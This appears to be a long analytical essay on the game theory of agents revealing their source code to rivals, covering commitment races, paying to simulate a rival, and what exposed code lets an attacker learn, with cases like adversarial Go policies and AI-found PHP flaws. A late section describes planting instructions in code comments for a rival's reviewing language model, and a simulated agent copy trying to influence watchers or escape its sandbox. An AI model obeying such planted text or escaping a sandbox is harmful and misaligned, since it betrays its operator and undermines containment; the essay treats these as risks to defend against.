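On the left, the row player chooses its probabilities first and the column player replies knowing them. An optimal *p* guarantees the row player at least *v*, even against an opponent that has read *p*. On the right, the column player goes first and can hold the row player to *v* without reading anything. Keeping *p* secret therefore could not guarantee the row player more than *v*, so revealing an optimal mixed strategy does not lower its guaranteed payoff, as long as the random draws stay private.

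People who plan patrols rely on this result. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) describes security games, in which an attacker can watch a defender long enough to learn how often it guards each place. Suppose one guard protects two shops, which are worth 3 and 1 to a thief, and the owner loses whatever the thief gains. If the guard spends three nights out of four at the richer shop, the thief averages 0.75 at either one, so knowing these probabilities doesn't help. But a thief who knows where the guard is each night robs the other shop and averages 1.5.

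### Why real agents still lose

The theorem's guarantee holds only for agents that play an optimal strategy, and in large games even highly capable agents have to settle for an approximation. Their errors do less harm while rivals don't know about them. A rival that only watched the 60% player would need roughly 100 rounds before the extra heads stood out clearly from chance, while one that read its source code would know about them before the first round. Agents that fight only one war don't get 100 rounds to learn from, so secrecy protects an imperfect strategy best in such conflicts. Researchers have measured considerable losses in exposed game-playing systems, as the next section describes.

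Being read also stops an agent from profiting from its rival's mistakes. If the column player shows heads 70% of the time out of habit, the row player can win 0.4 per round by always showing heads. Once the column player can read that plan, it will switch to tails. The row player's only safe strategy is then to flip a fair coin, which averages 0 however badly the column player plays.

Ordinary software produces "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting value called a seed, so a rival with the code and the seed can compute every future number. To keep its numbers private, an agent needs an unpredictable physical source, such as electrical noise, and has to sample it after the rival has read the code.

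Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, use rock-paper-scissors to show why it matters when a random choice is made. One designer submits a program that picks each move with probability 1/3 when it plays. Another rolls a die beforehand and submits a program that always plays the move the die selected. Each designer has a 1/3 chance of playing each move. An opponent who reads the code can beat the second program every time, but gains nothing from reading the first if it can't predict the random draws.

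An agent in a zero-sum contest has good reasons to hide its code and almost none to show it. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld told the podcast host Daniel Filan that trading firms don't reveal how their bots work because trading is close to zero-sum.

### Gaining from exposure

In Chicken, a program can benefit from having its code read. If the code plainly goes straight whatever happens, it works like a driver visibly throwing away the steering wheel. The reader swerves and gets 1, while the program gets 4. Both average 2 in the mixed equilibrium, so being read raises the program's payoff by 2 and lowers the reader's by 1.

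Chicken has several equilibria, so one could argue that the reader might have done badly even without reading. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example without that complication. The row player is the potential reader, and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the row player can't read the column player's program, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. The row player can work this out, so it plays Down and gets 2, and the column player gets 1. Now suppose the row player can read the column player's program, and that reading is optional and carries no penalty. The column player can then submit a program that plays Right. The row player's best response is Up, which gives the column player 2 and the row player 1, half of what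 it got when it couldn't read.

If reading is free and optional, the old equilibrium still exists but becomes fragile. If the column player might play Right by mistake, the row player does better to read than to play Down without reading, and once it reads, the column player prefers Right. If someone paid the row player to read, the old equilibrium would disappear.

Economists call this kind of advantage Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output before its competitor does. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and chooses its best response. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that when a leader can commit to a mixed strategy, its equilibrium payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as when both players move at once. The main reason is that a leader can always commit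 to what it would have played anyway. Most of the paper's conclusions fail with three or more players, so an agent with several rivals can't count on the same advantage.

A leader chooses its strategy knowing that the follower will see it. An agent whose rival steals its code chose without that knowledge. If its program was going to swerve, the rival will go straight, and the agent will get 1, where a program written to be read would have got it 4. So exposure helps an agent most when it can still rewrite its code before the rival looks, and is most dangerous when it wrote the code assuming nobody would look.

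### When the view is slightly wrong

No inspection of a rival's code is perfectly reliable, and Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight errors eliminate the leader's advantage. Suppose that the row player in the table above reads the program correctly 99% of the time, and that both players expect the program to play Right. If the inspection indicates Left, the row player will conclude that it was wrong and still play Up. But then the column player can submit a program that plays Left and get 3 instead of 2. Up and Right is therefore not an equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is again Down and Left.

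Chicken is more resistant to this problem. Going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, so if the follower ignores the evidence and swerves anyway, the leader gains nothing by breaking its commitment to go straight. However, Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain that a game with noisy observation has the same equilibria in which each player chooses a definite action as a game with no observation at all. In Chicken, these include the equilibrium in which the would-be leader swerves, so it can no longer be sure of getting its way. A commitment like Right is harder to sustain, because the leader would rather break it if it could do so unseen. The same is often true of promises to cooperate.

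Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. His game also has a mixed equilibrium that comes close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

The game in the table has one too. When the inspection is 99% accurate, the column player submits Right about 99.5% of the time and Left otherwise. If the inspection indicates Left, it is wrong two times out of three, and the row player plays Down about 51% of the time. If it indicates Right, the row player always plays Up. The column player averages 1.99, almost as much as it would if the inspection were perfect. The arrangement depends on the column player cheating occasionally, because that gives the row player a reason to act on the inspection's result.

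Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students, who played a similar game for five rounds, each against a new opponent. When the follower's information was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders made the commitment in the first round and 19 did so in the last. With 10% errors, the number rose from 7 to 14. So small errors didn't destroy the value of commitment for people who had time to learn, but two agents that meet only once would have no practice rounds.

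### Commitment races

If the first driver to commit to going straight in Chicken gets 4, both drivers want to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what may happen between agents that judge every choice purely by its expected consequences. Such agents give in to credible threats, because giving in has better consequences than a fight. They also make threats, because they expect others to give in. Each therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has thought carefully. If both drivers commit to going straight before learning of the other's commitment, both get 0.

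An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns of its rival's commitment before making its own, so "first" here does not necessarily refer to clock time. The agent may learn of the commitment by reading the rival's code or by working out what the rival must have done. Greater intelligence can therefore be a weakness, because a capable agent may predict a stubborn, simple rival in detail and give way to it, while the rival never thinks about the capable agent.

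Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. They use slightly different formulas for fairness, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

Economists have studied a similar race between states. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) recall Thomas Schelling's example of two people bargaining by post. Each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and there is no sale because the offers are incompatible. In their model, two states share a territory, and each can try to commit to a larger demand. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one state succeeds, the other gives way, and if both succeed, they go to war.

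When attempting to commit carries a small enough penalty, both states try, and war breaks out with probability *q*², which is 25% if *q* is 0.5 and 81% if *q* is 0.9. Trying is worthwhile even against a rival that is also trying, because the rival's attempt may fail. Source code that a rival can verify would presumably make commitments more reliable and so raise *q*, which could make this kind of war more likely. But if *q* were 1, an attempt against a rival that was certain to commit would gain nothing, and the states would be back in an ordinary game of Chicken.

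Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that sensible agents would not reward such commitments. Suppose two players divide $10, and one insists on $6 when the other considers $5 fair. The second player can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then averages just under $5 and would have done better to ask for an equal share.

In Chicken, a driver could apply the same rule by swerving slightly less than 3/4 of the time when the other driver has committed to going straight. The committed driver would then average just under 3, which is less than it gets when both swerve. The driver who follows the rule loses little, averaging just under 0.75 instead of 1. But the rule deters only a rival that learns of it before committing, so it works best when the driver's code is visible. Against a rival that has already committed, it leads to a crash about one time in four. Dai, who had worked on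 the problem since 2009, replied that he did not know how to generalise Yudkowsky's answer beyond particular games, and thought there might not be a good solution even in theory.

### Refusing to read

An agent might instead defend itself by not reading the other agent's code. In the game with Up and Down, the row player gets 2 if the column player knows that the row player won't read its code, but only 1 if the row player reads it. Similarly, a driver in Chicken who never looks at the other car can't be intimidated by seeing that its steering wheel is missing.

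However, refusal helps only if the rival learns of it in time. If the rival has already thrown away its steering wheel, a driver who refuses to look and goes straight gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by looking and swerving. Refusing to read is therefore also a commitment, and the rival can refuse to look at that commitment in turn, which starts the race again. Refusal is also hard to prove, because an agent can study a stolen file in private, and a very capable agent may be able to predict its rival without any file.

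A 2025 post on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, originally relied on this defence. Under its rule, an agent would not simulate the other agent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the post's author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument and fell back on the more modest claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster.

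An agent can more credibly refuse to read another agent's code if reading it takes a lot of resources. *The Fragility of Commitment* proves that in many standard games, when the follower has to give up even a little of its payoff to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it couldn't see the leader's action. A follower that is sure what the leader has done won't give up payoff to check, so the leader expects no check and has no reason to keep a commitment it would rather break.

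This protection is not very dependable. The same paper finds that commitment regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second mover chooses how many resources to put into observing the first more precisely, and finds an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value. An agent that wants to lead can also make its code easy to read. An agent that never reads gives up the conditional cooperation described in the previous section, so refusing to read makes sense only when the agent fears threats more than it needs trust.

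### Paying to simulate a rival

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer built their 2023 model to find out when a player would choose to read another player's program, and who would benefit. Player 1 can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn what player 2's program is about to do, and then play its best response. Player 2 chooses its program without knowing whether player 1 will do this. They assume that the code is authentic, that the simulation is always right, and that the program can't tell when it is being simulated.

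In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and can entrust it to a company's AI system. If the system cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If Alice keeps her money, neither gains anything. Without simulation, the company would defect, so Alice keeps her money.

Now suppose Alice can hire a programmer for $7,000 to simulate the system. The two sides can't settle into a routine where Alice always pays and the system always cooperates, because she would then be tempted to save the fee, and the company would be tempted to exploit her when she did. In the useful equilibrium, both act partly at random:

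- Let *d* be the probability that the system defects. Simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever it would have defected, so the simulation is worth exactly its price when 100,000*d* = 7,000, which gives *d* = 7%.
- Let *t* be the probability that Alice trusts the system without simulating it. Defecting then brings the company 150,000*t* on average, and cooperating brings it 25,000. The two are equal when *t* = 1/6, so Alice simulates the other 5/6 of the time.

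Alice averages $16,250 and the company $25,000, so both do much better than when she walks out. A lower simulation fee would make the company cheat less, with *d* falling to 1% at $1,000. It would not make Alice simulate more often, because her rate depends only on the company's temptation to cheat. The original equilibrium also survives at the $7,000 fee, because Alice walks out without paying for a simulation if the company is very likely to cheat.

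Kovařík and colleagues define a generalised trust game as one where both players would be better off than in any Nash equilibrium if player 2 could credibly commit to an action. They proved that, subject to a technical condition about ties, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game, provided simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

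Outside trust games, the results vary. In zero-sum games, only the simulating player can gain. In Chicken, if player 1 receives a subsidy that makes it always simulate, the only remaining equilibrium favours player 2. Player 1 then gets 1, which is a loss if it would otherwise have got 4 but makes no difference if it would have given way anyway. In some other games, both players want simulation to have a moderate cost, because one would lose out if simulation never happened and the other if it always did.

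Simulation can even harm both players. In another example, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, after which player 2 locks up its share with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess sends player 1 to jail, so player 1 doesn't try to steal the money. But if player 1 can easily simulate player 2's choice of password, it will steal the money. Player 2 foresees this and turns down the project, so neither earns the 100.

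### What private random draws change

In the 2023 model, simulation predicts even the program's random choices. In the 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues instead let the simulating player learn only their probabilities. Under this assumption, an optimal strategy in matching pennies is safe to reveal, but simulation no longer helps in the basic trust game.

Their trust game has slightly different payoffs. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. Each side gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses everything to Bob if it defects. Simulation costs $2,000. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He will notice that Alice would still trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, since she would still expect a profit. The same reasoning applies at 98%, and so on. If *x* is the probability of cooperation, trusting the robot brings Alice

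20,000*x* − 100,000(1 − *x*),

which is positive as long as *x* is above 5/6. By the time she decides, she has already paid for the simulation, so its cost no longer affects her choice. Bob can therefore lower *x* almost to 5/6. But Alice then has almost nothing to gain from trusting the robot and can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate in the first place. Bob has no reason to submit anything but a robot that defects, and Alice walks out.

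Alice would do better if Bob knew that she would reject any robot that cooperated less than 100% of the time. The model rules this out by assuming that after a simulation she always does what is best for her at that point. She could make the threat credible by having a program decide for her and showing Bob its code. Bob could also solve the problem himself by giving up private randomness and submitting a robot whose choice Alice can compute exactly.

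Kovařík and colleagues proved that reading only the probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, as long as the robot never picks a reply that is worse for both than another it could make. But reading the probabilities can help if Alice can partially trust the robot without the robot noticing. Suppose she can choose a safer arrangement that brings each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. She now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates more than about 88% of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he has to keep the rate above that. At 88%, Alice expects a profit of nearly $6,000 from full trust.

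In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, but occasionally submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes chooses partial trust without checking. Both benefit if simulation takes few enough resources. Reading the probabilities can also help when the players have to coordinate on one of several deals as well as trust each other. However, there is no simple general test for whether it would help both players, because deciding this for an arbitrary game is NP-hard.

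Private randomness also allows some deals that full prediction would prevent. In the password example, player 2's program can generate the password at random. Player 1 can then read how the program chooses a password without learning which one it will choose, so the joint project can go ahead. An agent that wants a rival's trust may therefore need to let the rival predict that it will cooperate, but not which passwords it will generate.

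## What a rival can learn from code before a conflict

An agent's code can contain passwords and other information that a rival could use against it. Suppose agent B reads agent A's code, the two fail to reach an agreement, and B starts planning an attack. A can still rewrite its code before the attack, but how much that helps depends on what B has learned.

### What the code gives away

B can most directly exploit A's planned responses. If A's code makes it retaliate only when a rival seizes more than 5% of its territory at once, B can take 4% of what remains at a time. After ten such steps, A will have lost about a third of its territory without retaliating.

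Learning A's threshold for retreat is just as useful to B. Suppose B values a disputed region at 11 and has to spend 6 for every 10 units of damage it does to A. If B thinks A is equally likely to give up the region after 10, 20 or 30 units of damage, no plan of attack is worthwhile. B would spend 12 on average if it fought until A retreated, and its expected loss would be larger if it planned to stop earlier. But if the code shows that A retreats after 10 units, B can win the region by spending 6.

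A can change a threshold in seconds, but this removes only part of the harm. B may also have read A's reasons for the old number, such as what the region is worth to A and how much damage A can absorb. If A really is better off stopping after 10 units, a higher threshold commits it to fighting past that point. Choosing the threshold at random can help, for the same reason that a mixed strategy can be safe to reveal.

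Errors in A's code may let B crash A, take control of it, or provoke it into a bad decision. A can remove the danger by repairing them, but it doesn't know which ones B has found. Suppose the code has 40 serious errors. Before the attack, A finds and repairs each with probability 0.9, and B finds each with probability 0.5. If the two searches are independent, B has two usable errors on average and an 87% chance of at least one. In practice the searches probably overlap, which helps A, because an error that is easy for one side to find is often easy for the other.

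Repairs can also reveal errors. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), three AI coding agents received security patches in compiled form, without the source code, and tried to identify each flaw and then exploit it. Their success rates were 64 to 79 percentage points higher for identifying flaws than for exploiting them. So if A repairs some of its copies before others, B may learn of errors it had missed, though it may not manage to exploit them.

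Code can reveal abilities that A has kept secret, such as a method for breaking into B's communications. B can then block the method, and A has to develop a new one. If the ability is unfinished, B has a reason to attack before A finishes it. B may not be able to find a hidden ability by reading a neural network's weights, but training a copy further may reveal it, as it did in the auditing game on sandbagging.

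Keys and passwords are the easiest secrets to replace. A can cancel the old ones and issue new ones, although B may still be able to decrypt old messages it recorded. Other stored knowledge is harder to make useless to B. If the code contains the location of A's reserves, A has to move the reserves. If it contains what A knows about B, B learns which of its own secrets have leaked. A neural network stores such knowledge in the same weights that produce its behaviour, so A can't simply leave the knowledge out when it shows B the weights.

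Learning A's techniques strengthens B even if no conflict follows. If A's training method needs a third of the computation that B's does, B can copy the method and train three times as much on the same hardware. B keeps the method even if A later changes its own code. With A's weights, B could also retrain A's network to serve B's goals.

Software companies have started to worry about this kind of copying. According to *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026), the makers of the drawing tool tldraw publicly considered hiding their tests in February 2026, because someone could direct an AI agent to rebuild the product from them. Steve Ruiz of tldraw later said this was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. Tests specify what a program should do, so a rival with access to them might be able to copy an ability without seeing the code that produces it.

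Bleasel thinks that open code was always free to copy, and that its value comes from things like its community, its maintainers and the trust that comes from being able to read it. That is a reasonable answer for a company selling a product, but it is less reassuring for A, because a rival that wants A's abilities for a war doesn't need A's community.

### The value of one fact about a defence

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measures what an attacker gains from knowing a single fact about its target. The attacker tries to fool an image classifier by altering pictures too slightly for people to notice. It can't see or query the target, so it designs the alterations to fool a substitute model of its own and hopes that they also fool the target. The defender chooses between an ordinary model and a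 "defended" one, built to resist such attacks, and the attacker makes the same choice for its substitute.

Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers usually did better when their substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. On a standard set of small images, undefended targets misclassified 77% of the altered images on average when the substitute was also undefended, and at most 28% when it was defended. Matching mattered much less against defended targets, which misclassified about 15% with an undefended substitute and 19% to 21% with a defended one, compared with 12% without an attack.

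Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a zero-sum game. The table shows the percentage of pictures from ImageNet, a larger set of images, that the target misclassifies under one of the nine attacks.

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitute undefended** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Substitute defended** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

In the Stackelberg version, the defender picks a model and the attacker learns which kind it is. The defender's best choice is a defended model, and the attacker replies with a defended substitute and gets 36.41%. In the Nash version, both choose in secret. The defender does best by using an undefended model 21.5% of the time, because an attacker that prepares for a defended target does slightly worse against an undefended one. This holds the attacker to 36.07%, so the defender loses 0.34 percentage points by revealing its choice.

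Across all nine attacks and both sets of images, transparency harmed the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points from transparency on ImageNet and nothing on the smaller images. These losses are small because the defender should nearly always use a defended model, and the attacker can guess this without being told.

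The losses also depend on the Stackelberg version requiring the defender to commit to one definite choice. By the minimax theorem, a defender would lose nothing by announcing that it leaves its model undefended 21.5% of the time, as long as the attacker didn't learn whether the model it faced was defended.

A rival with A's source code would know far more than one yes-or-no fact. With the weights, it could design alterations directly against the target instead of a substitute. Fenaux and colleagues note that attacks become more effective as the attacker learns more, but their games do not measure how much full access adds.

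### Practising against a copy

A more dramatic example comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (released in 2022, published in 2023) describes an attacking program that Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker could query the copy's network to see how it would respond to any position, but did not use the weights directly. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human.

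The attacker won by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding it, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo failed to detect the danger. Expert players who learned the trick could use it without a computer's help. It also worked to some extent against other strong Go programs that the attacker had never trained against, so a rival might learn something about A's weaknesses by studying a similar agent.

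KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. A 2024 follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none stopped newly trained attackers, which mostly found new versions of the same ring trick. A can therefore fix the particular mistake B found and still have the underlying weakness.

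The advantage here came from unlimited practice. A rival with a copy of KataGo can lose any number of practice games without KataGo's owner knowing, until it finds a trick it would have little chance of discovering in a single game. A's code would give B the same opportunity, provided B can also reproduce the situations in which A will act.

### Software flaws with and without the source

Security companies have compared how many flaws AI systems find in software with and without its source code. Escape ran the same AI tester on Photoview, a program for managing photo collections. The tester confirmed 12 flaws when it could only use the running program and 28 when it also had the source, with no false alarms in either case. Aikido's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI pentesting* covers more than 1,000 AI-run tests and reports that those with source code found seven times as many serious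 flaws as those with only partial information, and took 15 agent launches per finding instead of 31.

Both companies sell such tests, so they have an interest in showing that source access helps. Escape's comparison is better controlled because it used one tool on one program, but one program is a small sample. Aikido's tests presumably covered many clients' systems, and the clients that shared their code may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Still, both results suggest that source access gives an attacker a substantial advantage.

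Keeping the source secret offers less protection if the attacker has the compiled program, which contains the processor's instructions but not the names and comments that help people read them. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, built an AI system to search compiled Windows software for flaws. It found all 64 vulnerable functions in their benchmark and triggered a crash in 67.5% of cases. Standard coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, missed up to 15 of the functions and triggered no confirmed crashes. The system's specialised tools made up for much of the missing source code.

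Scrambling the code before showing it isn't a dependable defence either. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that scrambling sometimes made AI systems worse at detecting flaws and sometimes better.

Searching source code for flaws has also become cheap. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the security firm Searchlight Cyber gave that model the source code of WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites. The model found a flaw that let it send commands to a site's database without a password, then built on this to take full control of the server. The work took just over ten hours and cost about $25.

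### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker without a password run code on almost any server running PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August while auditing PHP's source code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Wiz team independently found both flaws some weeks later, with help from the same model and one of Google's. Calif used only generally available models and thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

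Nobody ran the same search without the source, so the case doesn't show how much access helped. It does show that separate searches can find the same bug, which helps a defender that searches first and acts on what it finds. The defenders here were slow to act. Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years.

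*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity to shortly after their release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that by 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. An agent that runs many copies of itself would face the same problem, because a repair protects only the copies that have received it.

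### Cal.com's decision to close its code

The scheduling company Cal.com closed its source code in April 2026, after five years as open source. Pumfleet, in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, gives security as the only reason. Finding flaws used to require skill and a lot of time, but now anyone can direct an AI system to search an open codebase systematically. Pumfleet compares publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault", and cites a 27-year-old flaw in the BSD kernel, which AI found and turned into working attacks within hours.

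Cal.com had also tried several AI security products, and each reported different flaws, so it had no reliable way to tell when its code was safe. It still publishes a version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, but the version its customers use is now very different, with rewritten systems for logging in and handling data. The rewriting matters because closing a project doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

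It's FOSS, a website about open-source software, replied that Cal.com treats AI only as a tool for attackers. Its counterexample is Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer who uses AI-assisted testing to find and fix kernel bugs. It also repeated the older argument that closing code doesn't make it safer and mainly reduces the number of people who check it.

By closing its code, Cal.com stops attackers from reading it but can still run AI tools on it. Its customers use the software over the internet, so attackers don't get a compiled copy to analyse either. If Photoview is typical, outsiders would then find fewer than half as many flaws. But Cal.com also loses the outsiders who would have reported flaws to it, and Pumfleet gives no figures for either effect.

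The case for openness is weaker for an agent that shows its code only to a rival. The Linux kernel benefits from openness because friendly reviewers report the errors they find, but B has a strong incentive to keep A's errors to itself.

### Programs that read their opponents

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) had language models write programs that compete in games. A tournament has 15 rounds, and each model edits its program before every round. Normally the models can't see each other's programs, but in one set of trials each model received a copy of its opponent's program from the previous round. These trials used three models and ran ten tournaments for each pair.

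| | Rounds in which it looked at the opponent's code | Rounds won | Change from the normal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that looked at its opponent's code least often gained the most, while the one that looked in nearly every round did slightly worse. Both players in each match could read the other's code, so these trials don't measure the value of one-sided access. Rounds within a tournament also depend on one another, which makes the smaller changes hard to distinguish from chance. The main text identifies the game as Core War, in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory, but an appendix identifies it as Halite.

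The effect was probably weak partly because these models were poor at using evidence. In the main tournaments, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each model's edits had any basis in what it had learned from earlier rounds or tests. Every model except the two Claude Sonnet models made edits with no such basis in more than 65% of rounds. The opponent could also change its program after the copy was made, so a countermove might come a round too late. Newer models would probably make better use of the access.

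### Extending the evidence to superintelligence

All these measurements come from systems with many errors, and a superintelligent agent might have far fewer. If A can verify most of its conventional code, as AI helped do for the xv6 kernel, B will have fewer bugs to find but could still learn A's thresholds, stored knowledge and techniques.

The Go program KataGo played better than any human and still had a weakness that people could learn to exploit, which is a reason to doubt that great ability removes exploitable mistakes. Its mistake was one of judgement, and an agent's judgement about wars or negotiations is much harder to verify than a program with a precise specification. However, KataGo is a narrow program that can't think about why it keeps losing. A general agent might notice that something was wrong and change its approach during the conflict.

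Disclosing A's code could do more or less harm if B is more intelligent. A superintelligent B would probably extract more from the code than any current system could. But it would also be better at working out A's plans and weaknesses from A's behaviour, much as AI systems already find flaws in compiled programs without the source. The harm from disclosure is the difference between what B can do with the code and what it could have done without it. No experiment on current systems shows whether that difference would grow or shrink.

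### Risks to the agent that reads

Reading a rival's code can also harm the reader. If B uses a language model to review the code, A can include text that the model may treat as instructions from B. The model might then report that dangerous code is safe, reveal B's secrets, or misuse any tools B has given it. A can put this text anywhere the model will read, including comments and stored data that don't affect how A's program runs.

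A could also plant false leads. For example, it might leave in an obvious weakness and monitor it closely, so that B plans its attack around the weakness and A sees the attack coming. Proof that the code is authentic doesn't rule this out, because the weakness is in the code that A runs. B would have to work out whether A knows about it.

The software that B uses to open and analyse the files may have bugs that a carefully made file could exploit. Running A's code is riskier, because a simulated copy of A might try to influence whoever is watching or try to escape the sandbox. These dangers grow with A's ability, so a weaker agent has more reason to be careful about what it runs.

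B can reduce the risk by doing the inspection on an isolated machine, giving the reviewer no power to act, and erasing the machine afterwards. It can also use simple tools wherever they are enough, because a program that compares two files byte by byte or checks the steps of a formal proof doesn't follow instructions it finds in the text. B can also limit the machine's output to a yes or no answer to a question B chose in advance. That leaves A very little room to pass on anything harmful, but it also greatly limits what B can learn.

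## Disclosure as an alternative to war

An agent that reveals its source code to a rival may help the rival fight better, but it may also persuade the rival not to fight. Political scientists have studied this possibility for decades in states that reveal military secrets.

### Why rational rivals fight

War destroys things the two sides could have divided. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders don't agree beforehand on a division that both prefer to fighting.

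In his model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs the sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ. A therefore expects *p* − *c*ₐ from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*ᵦ. If A's share in a peaceful division is *x*, both sides prefer peace when

*p* − *c*ₐ < *x* < *p* + *c*ᵦ.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists even when one side is much stronger. If A is nearly certain to win, the range lies close to 1, and B does better by giving up most of the prize than by fighting for it.

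The result assumes that neither side likes gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because rivals can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is a commitment problem. If rivals hold a lottery, for example, they still need a way to stop the loser from fighting.

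Fearon concluded that rational sides fight mainly because they can't commit to a deal or because they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it.

To see how commitment fails, suppose A and B share an income of 10 a year for ten years. B would win a war today with probability 0.6, but A is growing stronger, and from next year B's probability of winning will be 0.3. The winner of a war gets all the remaining income, and fighting costs each side 10. If B attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If it waits, A can give it at most 10 this year, and next year A will offer only what B could then expect from fighting, which is 0.3 × 90 − 10 = 17. B would get at most 27 by waiting, so it attacks. Both would have done better if B had received 6 every year, but A would have no reason to keep paying that much once it was stronger.

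A large advantage in striking first has a similar effect. If A wins with probability 0.65 when it attacks first and 0.4 when B does, and fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize, A needs at least 0.55 of the prize to refrain from attacking and B needs 0.5. These shares add up to 1.05, so no division gives both sides enough. An agent could solve either problem by binding itself to keep the peace, if its rival could verify its code and it could not change that code later.

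Private information is harder to deal with, because a weak side has good reason to say that it is strong. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but German leaders had expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. A state can support its words with an action that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but such actions can make war more likely.

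Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had another reason to stay silent, which was that explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at one in two if it attacked at once. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced how good its army was. Authentic source code would give an agent in Japan's position a way to be believed, but it would still expose the plan.

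### A hidden weapon

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each side 10. A wins with probability 0.7 if it has a hidden weapon and 0.5 if it doesn't. B thinks there is a 40% chance that A has the weapon, and makes one final offer. An armed A expects 60 from war, and an unarmed A expects 40. The table shows what B gets, assuming that A accepts any offer at least equal to what it expects from war and rejects anything less.

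| | A is armed (40%) | A is unarmed (60%) | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B offers 40** | 20, after a war | 60 | 44 |
| **B offers 60** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

B does better to offer 40, even though war then follows 40% of the time. B reasoned correctly and took a gamble that was good on average, but whether war breaks out depends on a fact it can't see. *War Is in the Error Term* makes a related point about Fearon's theory, comparing explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

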